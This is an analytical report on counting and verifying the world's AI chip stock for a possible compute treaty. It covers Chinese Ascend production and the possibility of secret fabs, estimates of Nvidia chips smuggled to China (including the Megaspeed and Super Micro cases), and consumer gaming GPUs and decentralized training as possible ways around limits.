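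If China refused access, foreign suppliers' sales records could still help set an upper limit on how many chips it could have made. IFP reports that Chinese firms have no share of the market for immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips, so foreign makers should know how many they have sold to China. Suppose one machine can make 4,000 exposures a day and each wafer needs 40. The machine can then process 100 wafers a day, or about 3,000 a month. Seven such machines would be enough for the high case in the example.

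This ceiling is very loose. If SMIC used all 60,000 of its monthly wafers for Ascend 950 dies at the middle yields, and memory were unlimited, it could make about 12 million chips a year, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends in 2026. Memory suppliers' records would narrow the gap, but CXMT, like SMIC, is Chinese and might also refuse to share them.

The count of chips can also be checked against how much computing power Chinese companies appear to use. ChinaTalk compared its count with a separate estimate based on what China's AI models need, and both came to about 2.8 million H100e, including smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese firms rent. The agreement is encouraging, but the count alone has a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If China refused to open the logs, an inspectorate could reasonably assume a figure near the top of that range until it saw them. This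 would give China a reason to open the logs, but the inspectorate would risk accusing it of hiding chips that never existed.

### Could somebody build a secret factory?

Controlling new chips at a few known factories works only if nobody can build another factory in secret. It is fairly safe to assume that nobody can do this from scratch today, because the factory would need foreign lithography machines, many other specialized tools, spare parts, experienced engineers and a supply of memory.

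Huawei's own factories are the closest thing to a test of whether chip plants can be hidden. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of plants and shell companies, for which Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. That made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost no purchases in 2022. Feith mentions dozens of plants that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. Analysts noticed these plants despite the shell companies, which suggests that large factories are hard to hide. But Huawei was mostly trying to hide who owned the plants rather than that they existed, and nobody knows how many plants analysts missed.

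A cheat may not need a new factory, since a small share of a declared factory's production could be enough and is much easier to hide than a factory. Sixteen thousand Ascend 950s have about the computing power of 8,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. At the middle yields, their dies would come from fewer than 1,000 wafers, which SMIC's advanced lines could make in about half a day. If the chips were 950DTs, they would need about 80,000 stacks of memory, or 4 percent of CXMT's expected output for 2026.

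Somebody could also convert a factory that officially makes older chips. IFP and Patel and colleagues both point out that ASML's NXT:1980 machine, which most Chinese buyers could still legally buy in 2025, can print chips of the Ascend's generation. Inspectors would need to visit every plant with such machines, including plants whose owners claim to make only simpler chips. They should also count machines still in crates, because Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment ahead of new export controls.

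The assumption would become much weaker if China made its own lithography machines, because foreign sales and service records would no longer show how many factories it could have. Chan reports that SMIC has begun testing a Chinese immersion machine and that a laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype of a more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machine. Neither is close to mass production. ASML sold its first immersion machine in 2003, and TSMC did not begin making 7-nanometer chips until 2018, using much better immersion machines. An analyst cited by IFP doubts that China will gain a meaningful share of this market within ten years. A treaty signed before then could bring Chinese toolmakers under inspection while there are still few of them.

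Changes in chip design could help a secret producer sooner. Some chips already use ordinary memory, so making them doesn't require a secret supply of HBM. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, which would let older machines produce denser chips, though it doesn't expect to do this with its Ascend chips until 2030. Epoch AI finds that US export controls leave out much of the bonding equipment that stacking requires.

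### Why this is harder than reconstructing nuclear production

Nuclear inspectors can use physical laws to check a plant's history, as they did with the uranium-235 balance in South Africa. A reactor's plutonium output depends closely on how much heat it produced. Even South Africa's electricity data were useful, because its enrichment plant had essentially one purpose.

A chip factory has no equivalent balance. Silicon is cheap, most of each wafer may end up as scrap, and the same machines can make phone processors one week and accelerators the next. Inspectors could tell from electricity records that SMIC was busy, but not what it was making. Without test results, yields of 5 and 20 percent are both believable, a fourfold difference in output from the same wafers.

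A finished chip at least contains evidence of its origin, as the teardowns of Huawei's chips showed. Chips also have a much shorter history than American plutonium, where most of the gap in the account was decades old by the time the government published it. If Epoch AI is right about 2026, Huawei will make more Ascends that year than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An inspectorate should start with the newest production logs, while the engineers who kept them are still in their jobs.

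## Chips diverted through grey markets

Smuggled Nvidia chips, unlike Huawei Ascends, first go through an ordinary foreign sale, often to a company in Southeast Asia that remains their owner on paper. They then reach China through a grey market, meaning trade outside the maker's authorized channels.

Smuggling to China is the best-measured case of chips leaving their recorded locations, because US export controls give prosecutors, reporters and researchers a reason to look for it. They have gathered evidence about restricted chips that reached China despite the controls. Nobody has made a similar effort to track chips that changed owners legally in places such as Texas or Germany.

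### Two estimates of the same chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e of hardware into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. US rules generally allow these rentals, and the chips remain in the locations listed in the records.

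A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. The researchers modeled these two steps separately. Since both models describe the same chips, their results should roughly agree.

The diversion model starts with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative reporting, that total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100e of that. The model lowers the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

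The resale model starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips. The model multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells per year. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

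Sales per dealer are the weak point of the resale model. The assumed range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a nearly 60-fold difference. The researchers raised the ceiling to 40,000 a year for April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20, because one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

The final estimate averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on the diversion model. It is still closer to the resale model's median, because both distributions have long upper tails and a single very high draw raises an average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent. The models share some evidence, including five cases. If reporters missed a whole type of smuggling, both models' estimates would probably be too low.

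### How much the detection rate matters

The diversion model depends most on a guess about what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60 percent. The researchers based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). They expect a higher detection rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments.

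A simplified version of the model is

*smuggled total = alleged total × share that is true and reached China ÷ detection rate*

The researchers count between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 191,000. A further 20 percent discount for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000.

| Detection rate | Smuggled total (H100e) | Part that nobody has detected (H100e) |
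|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,380,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

The totals in the top and bottom rows are close to the ends of the model's range, so the detection rate accounts for most of that range. An inspectorate would care most about the chips in the last column, because it would have no leads on them. The values in that column vary by a factor of 36.

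Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the listed cases. At a rate of 25 percent, each listed chip counts as four. Megaspeed's stock count is disputed, and the simplified total ranges from about 430,000 H100e if none of its missing chips went to China to 790,000 if all of them did.

A single rate may not suit every case either. A scheme worth billions of dollars is presumably harder to hide than a small shipment of A100s, and if the biggest schemes are already known, multiplying them by four gives far too high a total. But the Super Micro charges became public only in March 2026, about ten months after the largest shipments they describe, so other large cases could still be under investigation.

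### Other estimates and a check from trade data

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Part of its evidence came from online listings. When sellers stated their stock, server listings offered about 1,200 GPUs on average and card listings about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025.

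| Median estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips in both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians of uncertain quantities don't add up exactly.) The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes smugglers carried newer models, with Blackwells making up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

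The three estimates are related, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS method.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference were AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. Some of it may be ordinary servers, or goods that the two customs services classify differently. Even so, Chinese importers seem to have declared a lot of equipment that the exporters did not.

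### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarized a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its 2023 launch and November 2025. The figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and covers 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers and racks, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is at least 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports.

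Smuggling is one possible explanation. Some of the chips could also have been in storage, waiting for a finished building or a power connection. Nvidia says it inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. Others may have arrived after the inspectors left, since a batch of Blackwells came in as late as November 2025. Megaspeed could also have sold equipment to another company in the region. A nuclear material balance would account for removals, but the public figures include only additions and a closing stock, and their dates may not match.

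Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025, it said that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and that there was no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the allegations "thoroughly investigated and debunked". But a finding of no violation doesn't establish where 50,000 GPUs were.

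Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Later inspections may have settled Nvidia's doubts, but "debunked" seems too strong given this testimony.

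The cutoff also seems to have had limited effect. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the average value per GPU of Megaspeed's imports through November 2025, $787 million would buy about 23,000 GPUs, or fewer if they were newer models. Nvidia could refuse to ship to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed reportedly also bought from a server maker.

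Huang told the senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That fairly describes the problem with sales records. Huang has also acknowledged a romantic relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that he broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*), but an inspectorate would still want its chip count from a source other than the seller.

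Several governments are now investigating:

- Malaysia is looking into whether anyone re-exported AI hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.
- Singapore is investigating possible offences there. Its home affairs ministry says that the former executive was among the people investigated, as one of Megaspeed's key controllers, and that the investigation did not concern espionage (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) carries the statement).
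- On December 8, US prosecutors alleged that a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, used front companies to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. This appears to be the first time that US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The company is not a defendant.

The December charges don't settle what happened to the 50,000 GPUs. Servers that Shao's companies ordered may never have entered Megaspeed's import records, in which case the GPUs in them would be in addition to the 50,000.

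In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle whether any chips were diverted if it matches each serial number to an import record and documents every removal. A total alone would be much weaker evidence, because newer purchases could have replaced older chips that were removed.

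### The Super Micro prosecution

Shao joined a case that began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send Super Micro servers to China without licences. Super Micro, an American manufacturer, is not a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that false documents named this company as the end user while brokers sent the servers on to China.

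The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the intermediary bought. Prosecutors gave a figure for only about $510 million of diverted servers, all from late April to mid-May 2025, though the indictment also alleges that most of the servers ended up in China. An inventory should list the two figures separately.

Until the investigation, the manufacturer's records showed a sale, a delivery and an owner, which would have satisfied an auditor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during a physical check in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the participants had deceived the team and that the real servers were already in China.

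The only guilty plea so far came from Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former manager in Taiwan, remain at large. Sun's plea supports the claim that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers were diverted. Testimony about who received them would be more useful for an inventory than the conviction.

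The December charges also mean that the smuggling estimates may count some servers twice. Epoch AI lists Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases because Megaspeed did not appear to be the intermediary in the March indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) now alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, among others. The two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the listed computing power, so anyone adding them together again should first compare the servers' serial numbers.

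### Smaller cases

The false owner can be almost any kind of company. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that the recorded buyer was a real-estate firm, Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses the defendants of using fake contracts and falsified paperwork. The case involves 400 A100s, which amount to only about 126 H100e, but that would still be nearly eight times a legal threshold of 16 H100e.

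Singapore's main case concerns 917 servers that one firm, Aperia International, sold to two others in 41 transactions. By November 2026 the authorities had charged five people and six companies, mostly with fraud or money laundering. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes preliminary findings that Dell and Super Micro servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. It is still unclear where they went next. If each of the 917 servers held eight GPUs, the usual number, they held about 7,300 in total.

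Singapore also shows why billing addresses are an unreliable guide to where chips are. In February 2025 a minister told the country's parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered there brought in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. Nvidia billed other sales to businesses in Singapore but shipped the goods elsewhere.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and they allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight chips per server and about 2.5 H100e per chip, those 74 would provide about 1,500 H100e. A batch can evidently be split on the way, so an inventory has to track each server rather than each order. A plea agreement in a Houston case indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

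Failed attempts to buy chips for smuggling need to be counted separately, because those chips never left the seller and including them would overstate the number in China. A second American indictment in March 2026 concerned Super Micro servers that were to travel through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it.

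Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. A tracker can reveal a shipment's route, but only if officials already suspect the shipment, and only until somebody finds the tracker. Location attestation, in which the chip helps to prove where it is, would avoid that weakness on chips that support it. Sellers have had to ask about the servers they already delivered. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether Southeast Asian customers still had the servers they had bought.

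### Entering a diverted chip in the books

Nvidia's sales figures already include diverted chips, so finding one in China does not increase the world's stock. The inspectorate should subtract it from the recorded owner's total and add it to the actual holder's. The table makes this adjustment for the central smuggling estimate, assuming that all the smuggled chips were counted in the row for other buyers.

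| Holder | Before the correction (million H100e) | After it (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Chinese buyers | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| All other buyers | 3.36 | 2.70 |
| Total | 20.2 | 20.2 |

Adding 660,000 to China's count without subtracting it elsewhere would raise the total to almost 20.9 million, and inspectors would then search for chips that were never made. An estimate of hidden chips could double-count the smuggled ones in the same way. If the 3.36 million H100e of other buyers' chips count as untraced, that figure already includes the smuggled chips, which would make up nearly half of it at the top of the smuggling interval.

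An unproven allegation of diversion should not change whose name a chip is recorded under. For Megaspeed, the books could list 86,000 GPUs as seen and 50,000 as imported but not seen, all under Megaspeed's name. If inspectors later found 10,000 of the unseen GPUs in a Chinese data center, they would remove those 10,000 from Megaspeed's name and leave the other 40,000 listed as not seen.

The one exception to this rule is a working chip that somebody stole from a factory, or wrote off as faulty and then sold. The sales total may never have included that chip, so the inspectorate would have to add it and correct the factory's records.

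### What Chinese records and an amnesty would change

Chinese buyers' records could replace much of this guesswork. Because resale is legal in China, many buyers probably have ordinary invoices and list the servers among their assets. Inspectors could match the servers' serial numbers to records from Nvidia and the server makers, which would identify both the supposed owner and the real one.

The records could also be used to measure the detection rate. If inspectors picked 10,000 smuggled chips at random from Chinese data centers and found that 2,500 had serial numbers from known cases, the estimated rate would be about 25 percent. But the sample would have to include buyers who had not come forward. Companies already exposed by an investigation have less to lose by declaring their chips, so a sample of volunteers would probably make the detection rate look too high and the hidden stock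 too small.

Few buyers would declare their servers if they could lose them or be prosecuted as a result. An amnesty would remove some of that risk, but China could not grant all of it because the exports broke American law, so the United States would have to take part. It would also have to decide whether to include brokers, who know the routes and may be the only people with records of several successive sales. Prosecutors would have good reason to object, since the threat of prison helps them get cooperation like Sun's.

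Some buyers would probably stay silent anyway. American prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for missile and radar systems. China might refuse to let inspectors see such companies' records even if it accepted inspections elsewhere.

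An amnesty could protect people who bought or held smuggled chips before a fixed date, provided they handed over the serial numbers and named their suppliers. It could exclude anyone who made a false declaration. The date should fall before governments announce the plan. Otherwise smugglers would have a reason to move more chips before the cutoff, which would add to the stock the amnesty was meant to uncover.

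## Gaming GPUs and other consumer hardware

Most people who own a consumer GPU bought it in a shop to play games, and nobody recorded their names. Unlike people who hold smuggled accelerators, they have little reason to think they own something unusual. Each card is weak, but together they may have as much computing power as a large part of the world's accelerators. An inspectorate has to decide whether that total matters.

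### The size of the consumer stock

Jon Peddie's market research firm counts the graphics cards that manufacturers ship for desktop PCs. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports 44.8 million cards for 2025 and forecasts 33.6 million for 2028. Peddie blames the recent fall in shipments on AI data centers buying so much memory that its price rose.

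Nobody has to report when a card stops working, so its working life is partly a guess. Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) forecast that 152 million cards would be in use by 2029. His later *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* forecast 193 million by 2030. With about 40 million new cards a year, those totals imply a working life of four to five years. Some cards last longer. Schroth's *November Steam Survey* (2026) notes that the five-year-old RTX 3060 tied for the most common card in October 2026 among users of Steam, an online store for PC games.

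Nvidia's gaming cards run at half their full 16-bit speed when they add up results as precisely as training usually requires. The RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card in Nvidia's current range, performs about 210 trillion FLOP per second at that precision and 419 trillion with less precise addition, so it counts as either 0.21 or 0.42 H100e. The table uses the lower figure. Its shares of Steam users come from TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* for the first two cards, Tom's Hardware's *Linux usage hits an all-time high in Steam Hardware Survey* for the RTX 5080, and Mujtaba (2026), *AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs Appear On Steam Hardware Survey*, for the RTX 5090.

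| Card | Share of Steam systems | Memory (GB) | H100e per card | Cards equal to 8,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 3.57% (November 2026) | 12 | 0.026 | 310,000 |
| RTX 5070 | 3.68% (November 2026) | 12 | 0.062 | 128,000 |
| RTX 5080 | 0.96% (late 2025) | 16 | 0.11 | 70,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.60% (December 2025) | 32 | 0.21 | 38,000 |

The last column shows how many cards would match the 8,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. It assumes that gaming cards work together as well as H100s do, which they don't.

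The next table multiplies shipments by working life and average speed. The low average speed is slightly above that of the RTX 3060, and the high one is based on newer cards and lower-precision arithmetic.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards shipped per year (million) | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Working life (years) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Cards in use (million) | 140 | 200 | 270 |
| Average H100e per card | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
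| Total (million H100e) | 4.2 | 10 | 27 |

The middle figure is half of the 20.2 million H100e of accelerators that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, and the high figure exceeds that total. Counting laptops would raise these figures. The consumer share is shrinking because the accelerator stock has been more than doubling each year while card shipments have stayed roughly flat.

The fastest cards matter most to a violator. If 0.60 percent of 200 million cards were RTX 5090s, there would be 1.2 million of them, totaling about 250,000 H100e. This estimate is rough because the Steam survey is a poor census. Jon Peddie Research's *Surprise Steam says more gamers use Nvidia than AMD* notes that participation is optional and anonymous, and that the results mix desktop cards with laptop and built-in graphics. TechPowerUp adds that the RTX 5070's leads in February and September 2026 coincided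 with large jumps in the share of Chinese-language users.

The survey's memory figures may also be wrong. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that 24 GB cards were in 2.32 percent of systems in November. But the share of systems with 16 GB cards fell by more than nine percentage points in one month without a matching change in the list of card models, and TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug.

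### One gaming card against one H100

The table compares the RTX 5090 with the server version of the H100, using Nvidia's specifications.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed for training (trillion FLOP per second) | 210 | 989 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 80 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 3.35 |
| Fastest link to another chip, each way (gigabytes per second) | 64, through the PC's ordinary slot | 450, through a dedicated link |
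| Maximum power (watts) | 575 | 700 |
| Intended use | A home PC or workstation | Continuous work in a server |
| Data-center use under Nvidia's licence | Barred, except for blockchain work | Allowed |

Common training methods use about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One RTX 5090 can therefore hold about two billion parameters during training, and an H100 can hold five billion. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so holding a single copy during training would take at least 336 RTX 5090s or 135 H100s. Most gaming cards have far less memory than the 5090.

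Nvidia's current gaming cards have no dedicated link for exchanging results. Cards in the same PC exchange data through its ordinary expansion slots, and cards in different PCs exchange it over a network. These connections are slow enough that the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the H100e totals above overstate what gaming cards could do in training.

**Power and reliability.** RTX 5090s use nearly four times as much electricity as H100s for the same amount of arithmetic. Matching 8,000 H100s would take 38,000 RTX 5090s, which would draw about 22 megawatts before cooling and so be easier to notice. Hardware would also fail more often, because there would be more cards and their machines weren't designed to run at full load for months.

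Since the end of 2017, Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software has barred most use in data centers. The restriction wouldn't stop anyone who was already breaking a treaty, but it discourages honest cloud companies from filling buildings with gaming cards, which makes anyone who does so more conspicuous.

Price is the gaming card's main advantage. At its launch price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 cost about $9,400 per H100e, roughly a third of what an H100 cost. That might appeal to buyers who can tolerate the slow links.

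The links also matter much less for running a model than for training one. The one-terabyte open models that Barnett describes would fit in the memory of 32 RTX 5090s. Two of the 512 GB desktop computers that Apple has sold would also hold such a model, though they would run it slowly. Restricting consumer hardware is therefore a poor way to stop people from using a leaked model.

### Training across scattered machines

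A violator might try to use cards where they already are, in homes and offices. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes projects by how many parties supply the computers and how many places the computers are in. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites but controlled the whole effort. The company Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1, which used computers from many contributors. An inspectorate would need different methods for these two arrangements, because a single owner could keep many small sites secret, while a project that needs thousands of volunteers has to advertise.

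Home internet connections are very slow for training a model across many computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, which is 60,000 times slower than the H100's dedicated link. With the simplest method, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years. Developers have since found ways to exchange much less data, with some loss in model quality. Epoch AI expects that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will assemble enough computers for it this decade.

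By the end of 2025, the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. In 2026, Scott Alexander estimated in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that the largest successful decentralized run was still at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and noted that it had used AI accelerators rather than consumer hardware.

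Epoch AI found that decentralized training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap between them would close in five to six years, and it should have halved in the first six months of 2026. Alexander's figure doesn't show that halving, but it may just repeat Epoch AI's.

Training runs that use a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs would hardly threaten a sanctioned project that only needs to stay ahead, but they matter more under a treaty with a fixed compute limit. The largest of these runs had already used 60 percent of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow. Epoch AI measured the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, but 10^26 FLOP would take three and a half years.

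Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a training network of that speed could complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about the amount used to train GPT-4. But protein simulations divide into pieces that mostly run separately, so the same computers would contribute less to training a model.

Plan A estimates that a frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might barely manage that, but not in secret, and this seems right. Criminals have secretly taken over millions of home computers, but 5 percent of the world's devices would be hundreds of millions.

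The estimate is reassuring only as long as the dangerous model is a frontier model. If better methods cut the computing power needed for today's abilities tenfold a year, as Ho thinks likely, then in two years matching today's frontier would take a hundredth of the computing power it takes now. The share of all devices needed would fall to 0.05 to 0.1 percent. That is still millions of devices, but people have gathered consumer hardware on that scale before.

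### What Ethereum mining showed

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, known as miners, to solve numerical puzzles that graphics cards handled well. Miners bought millions of cards through ordinary shops and wholesalers. Some ran one card at home, and others filled warehouses. Their buying was the closest thing yet to a test of whether outsiders would notice a huge, largely anonymous accumulation of gaming cards.

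Outsiders could estimate the number of cards from the network's total puzzle-solving speed, which was public and peaked in 2022 at about 10^15 attempts per second. Common cards made 30 to 100 million attempts per second, which implies 10 to 33 million cards. If purpose-built mining machines did a fifth of the work, the range falls to 8 to 27 million. Even if every card had been as fast as an RTX 3060, they would have totaled only 210,000 to 700,000 H100e, and many were older and much weaker.

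Finding the cards was harder. Miners usually joined pools, which shared out the rewards and could see members' internet addresses, but a member could hide their address by using a relay. Large farms were noisy and hot, and used enough electricity for utilities to notice. When China cracked down on mining in 2021, Ethereum's total mining speed fell by roughly a quarter and recovered within months. That suggests at least a quarter of the network had been in China, but we can't tell from the drop where the machines went or how many kept running in secret.

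Nvidia didn't give outsiders a reliable count either. In 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining had contributed to its gaming revenue in 2017. The commission found that Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, had reported strong demand from miners. An inspectorate should therefore ask for internal sales reports as well as shipment totals.

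Ethereum stopped using miners on September 15, 2022. Some miners switched to smaller cryptocurrencies, while others turned off their machines and sold the cards second-hand. That same day, the public measure of Ethereum's puzzle-solving speed became useless for counting cards. It had worked only because miners had to report their results to get paid, and a secret AI project would have no reason to publish anything similar.

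Mining farms would also have made poor training clusters. Mining required little communication between cards, so miners often connected many of them to one cheap PC through very slow links. The miners' buildings, power contracts and experience were more useful for AI. CoreWeave, for example, began as an Ethereum miner and later bought data-center chips. An inspectorate would benefit from keeping a list of former mining sites, because they already have the power supply that a hidden cluster would need.

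### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Some Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards to make them better for AI. They remove the processor from an RTX 4090 and mount it on a new board with 48 GB of memory, twice the usual 24 GB, and a slimmer cooler that fits in a server. The rebuilt card still lacks fast links to other cards, but it can hold larger models, and more cards fit into each machine. US export rules have covered the RTX 4090 since late 2023, so workshops may be using smuggled cards as well as second-hand ones.

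Rebuilding causes two problems for an inventory. The new card has twice the memory its original model name implies, so an inspector has to check the memory instead of trusting the label. The workshop may also throw away the old board along with its serial number, so any record should use an identifier inside the processor if the manufacturer provides one.

Workshops that rebuild thousands of cards are also useful to an inspectorate, because there are far fewer of them than owners of gaming PCs. Each has to buy cards, memory chips and circuit boards in bulk, and knows who buys the rebuilt cards.

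### Ways to treat consumer cards

One option is to ignore consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten do this, leaving to further research whether consumer GPUs or ordinary processors could be used to break an agreement. This is a sensible way to limit a study, but if a treaty did the same, violators would know which hardware to buy. Ignoring consumer hardware takes no effort and is probably safe for now if the regime is only meant to control frontier models. It becomes riskier as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

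Alexander reports that Plan A would leave existing laptops and phones alone. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments could restrict future models by limiting sales through tradable permits, redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. At current growth rates, production would not double until the mid-2030s.

Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved its speed at Ethereum mining. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by mid-2022 miners had tools that got around it on most cards. A lasting restriction would have to be part of the chip's physical design, which is difficult because games increasingly use the same arithmetic as AI training.

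Any new design would also take years to replace the old cards. In the middle case above, manufacturers ship a fifth of the stock each year. Peddie forecasts shipments of 33.6 million cards in 2028, and at that rate replacing 200 million would take six years. In *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, Peddie (2026) questions how often gamers will keep buying new cards at higher prices.

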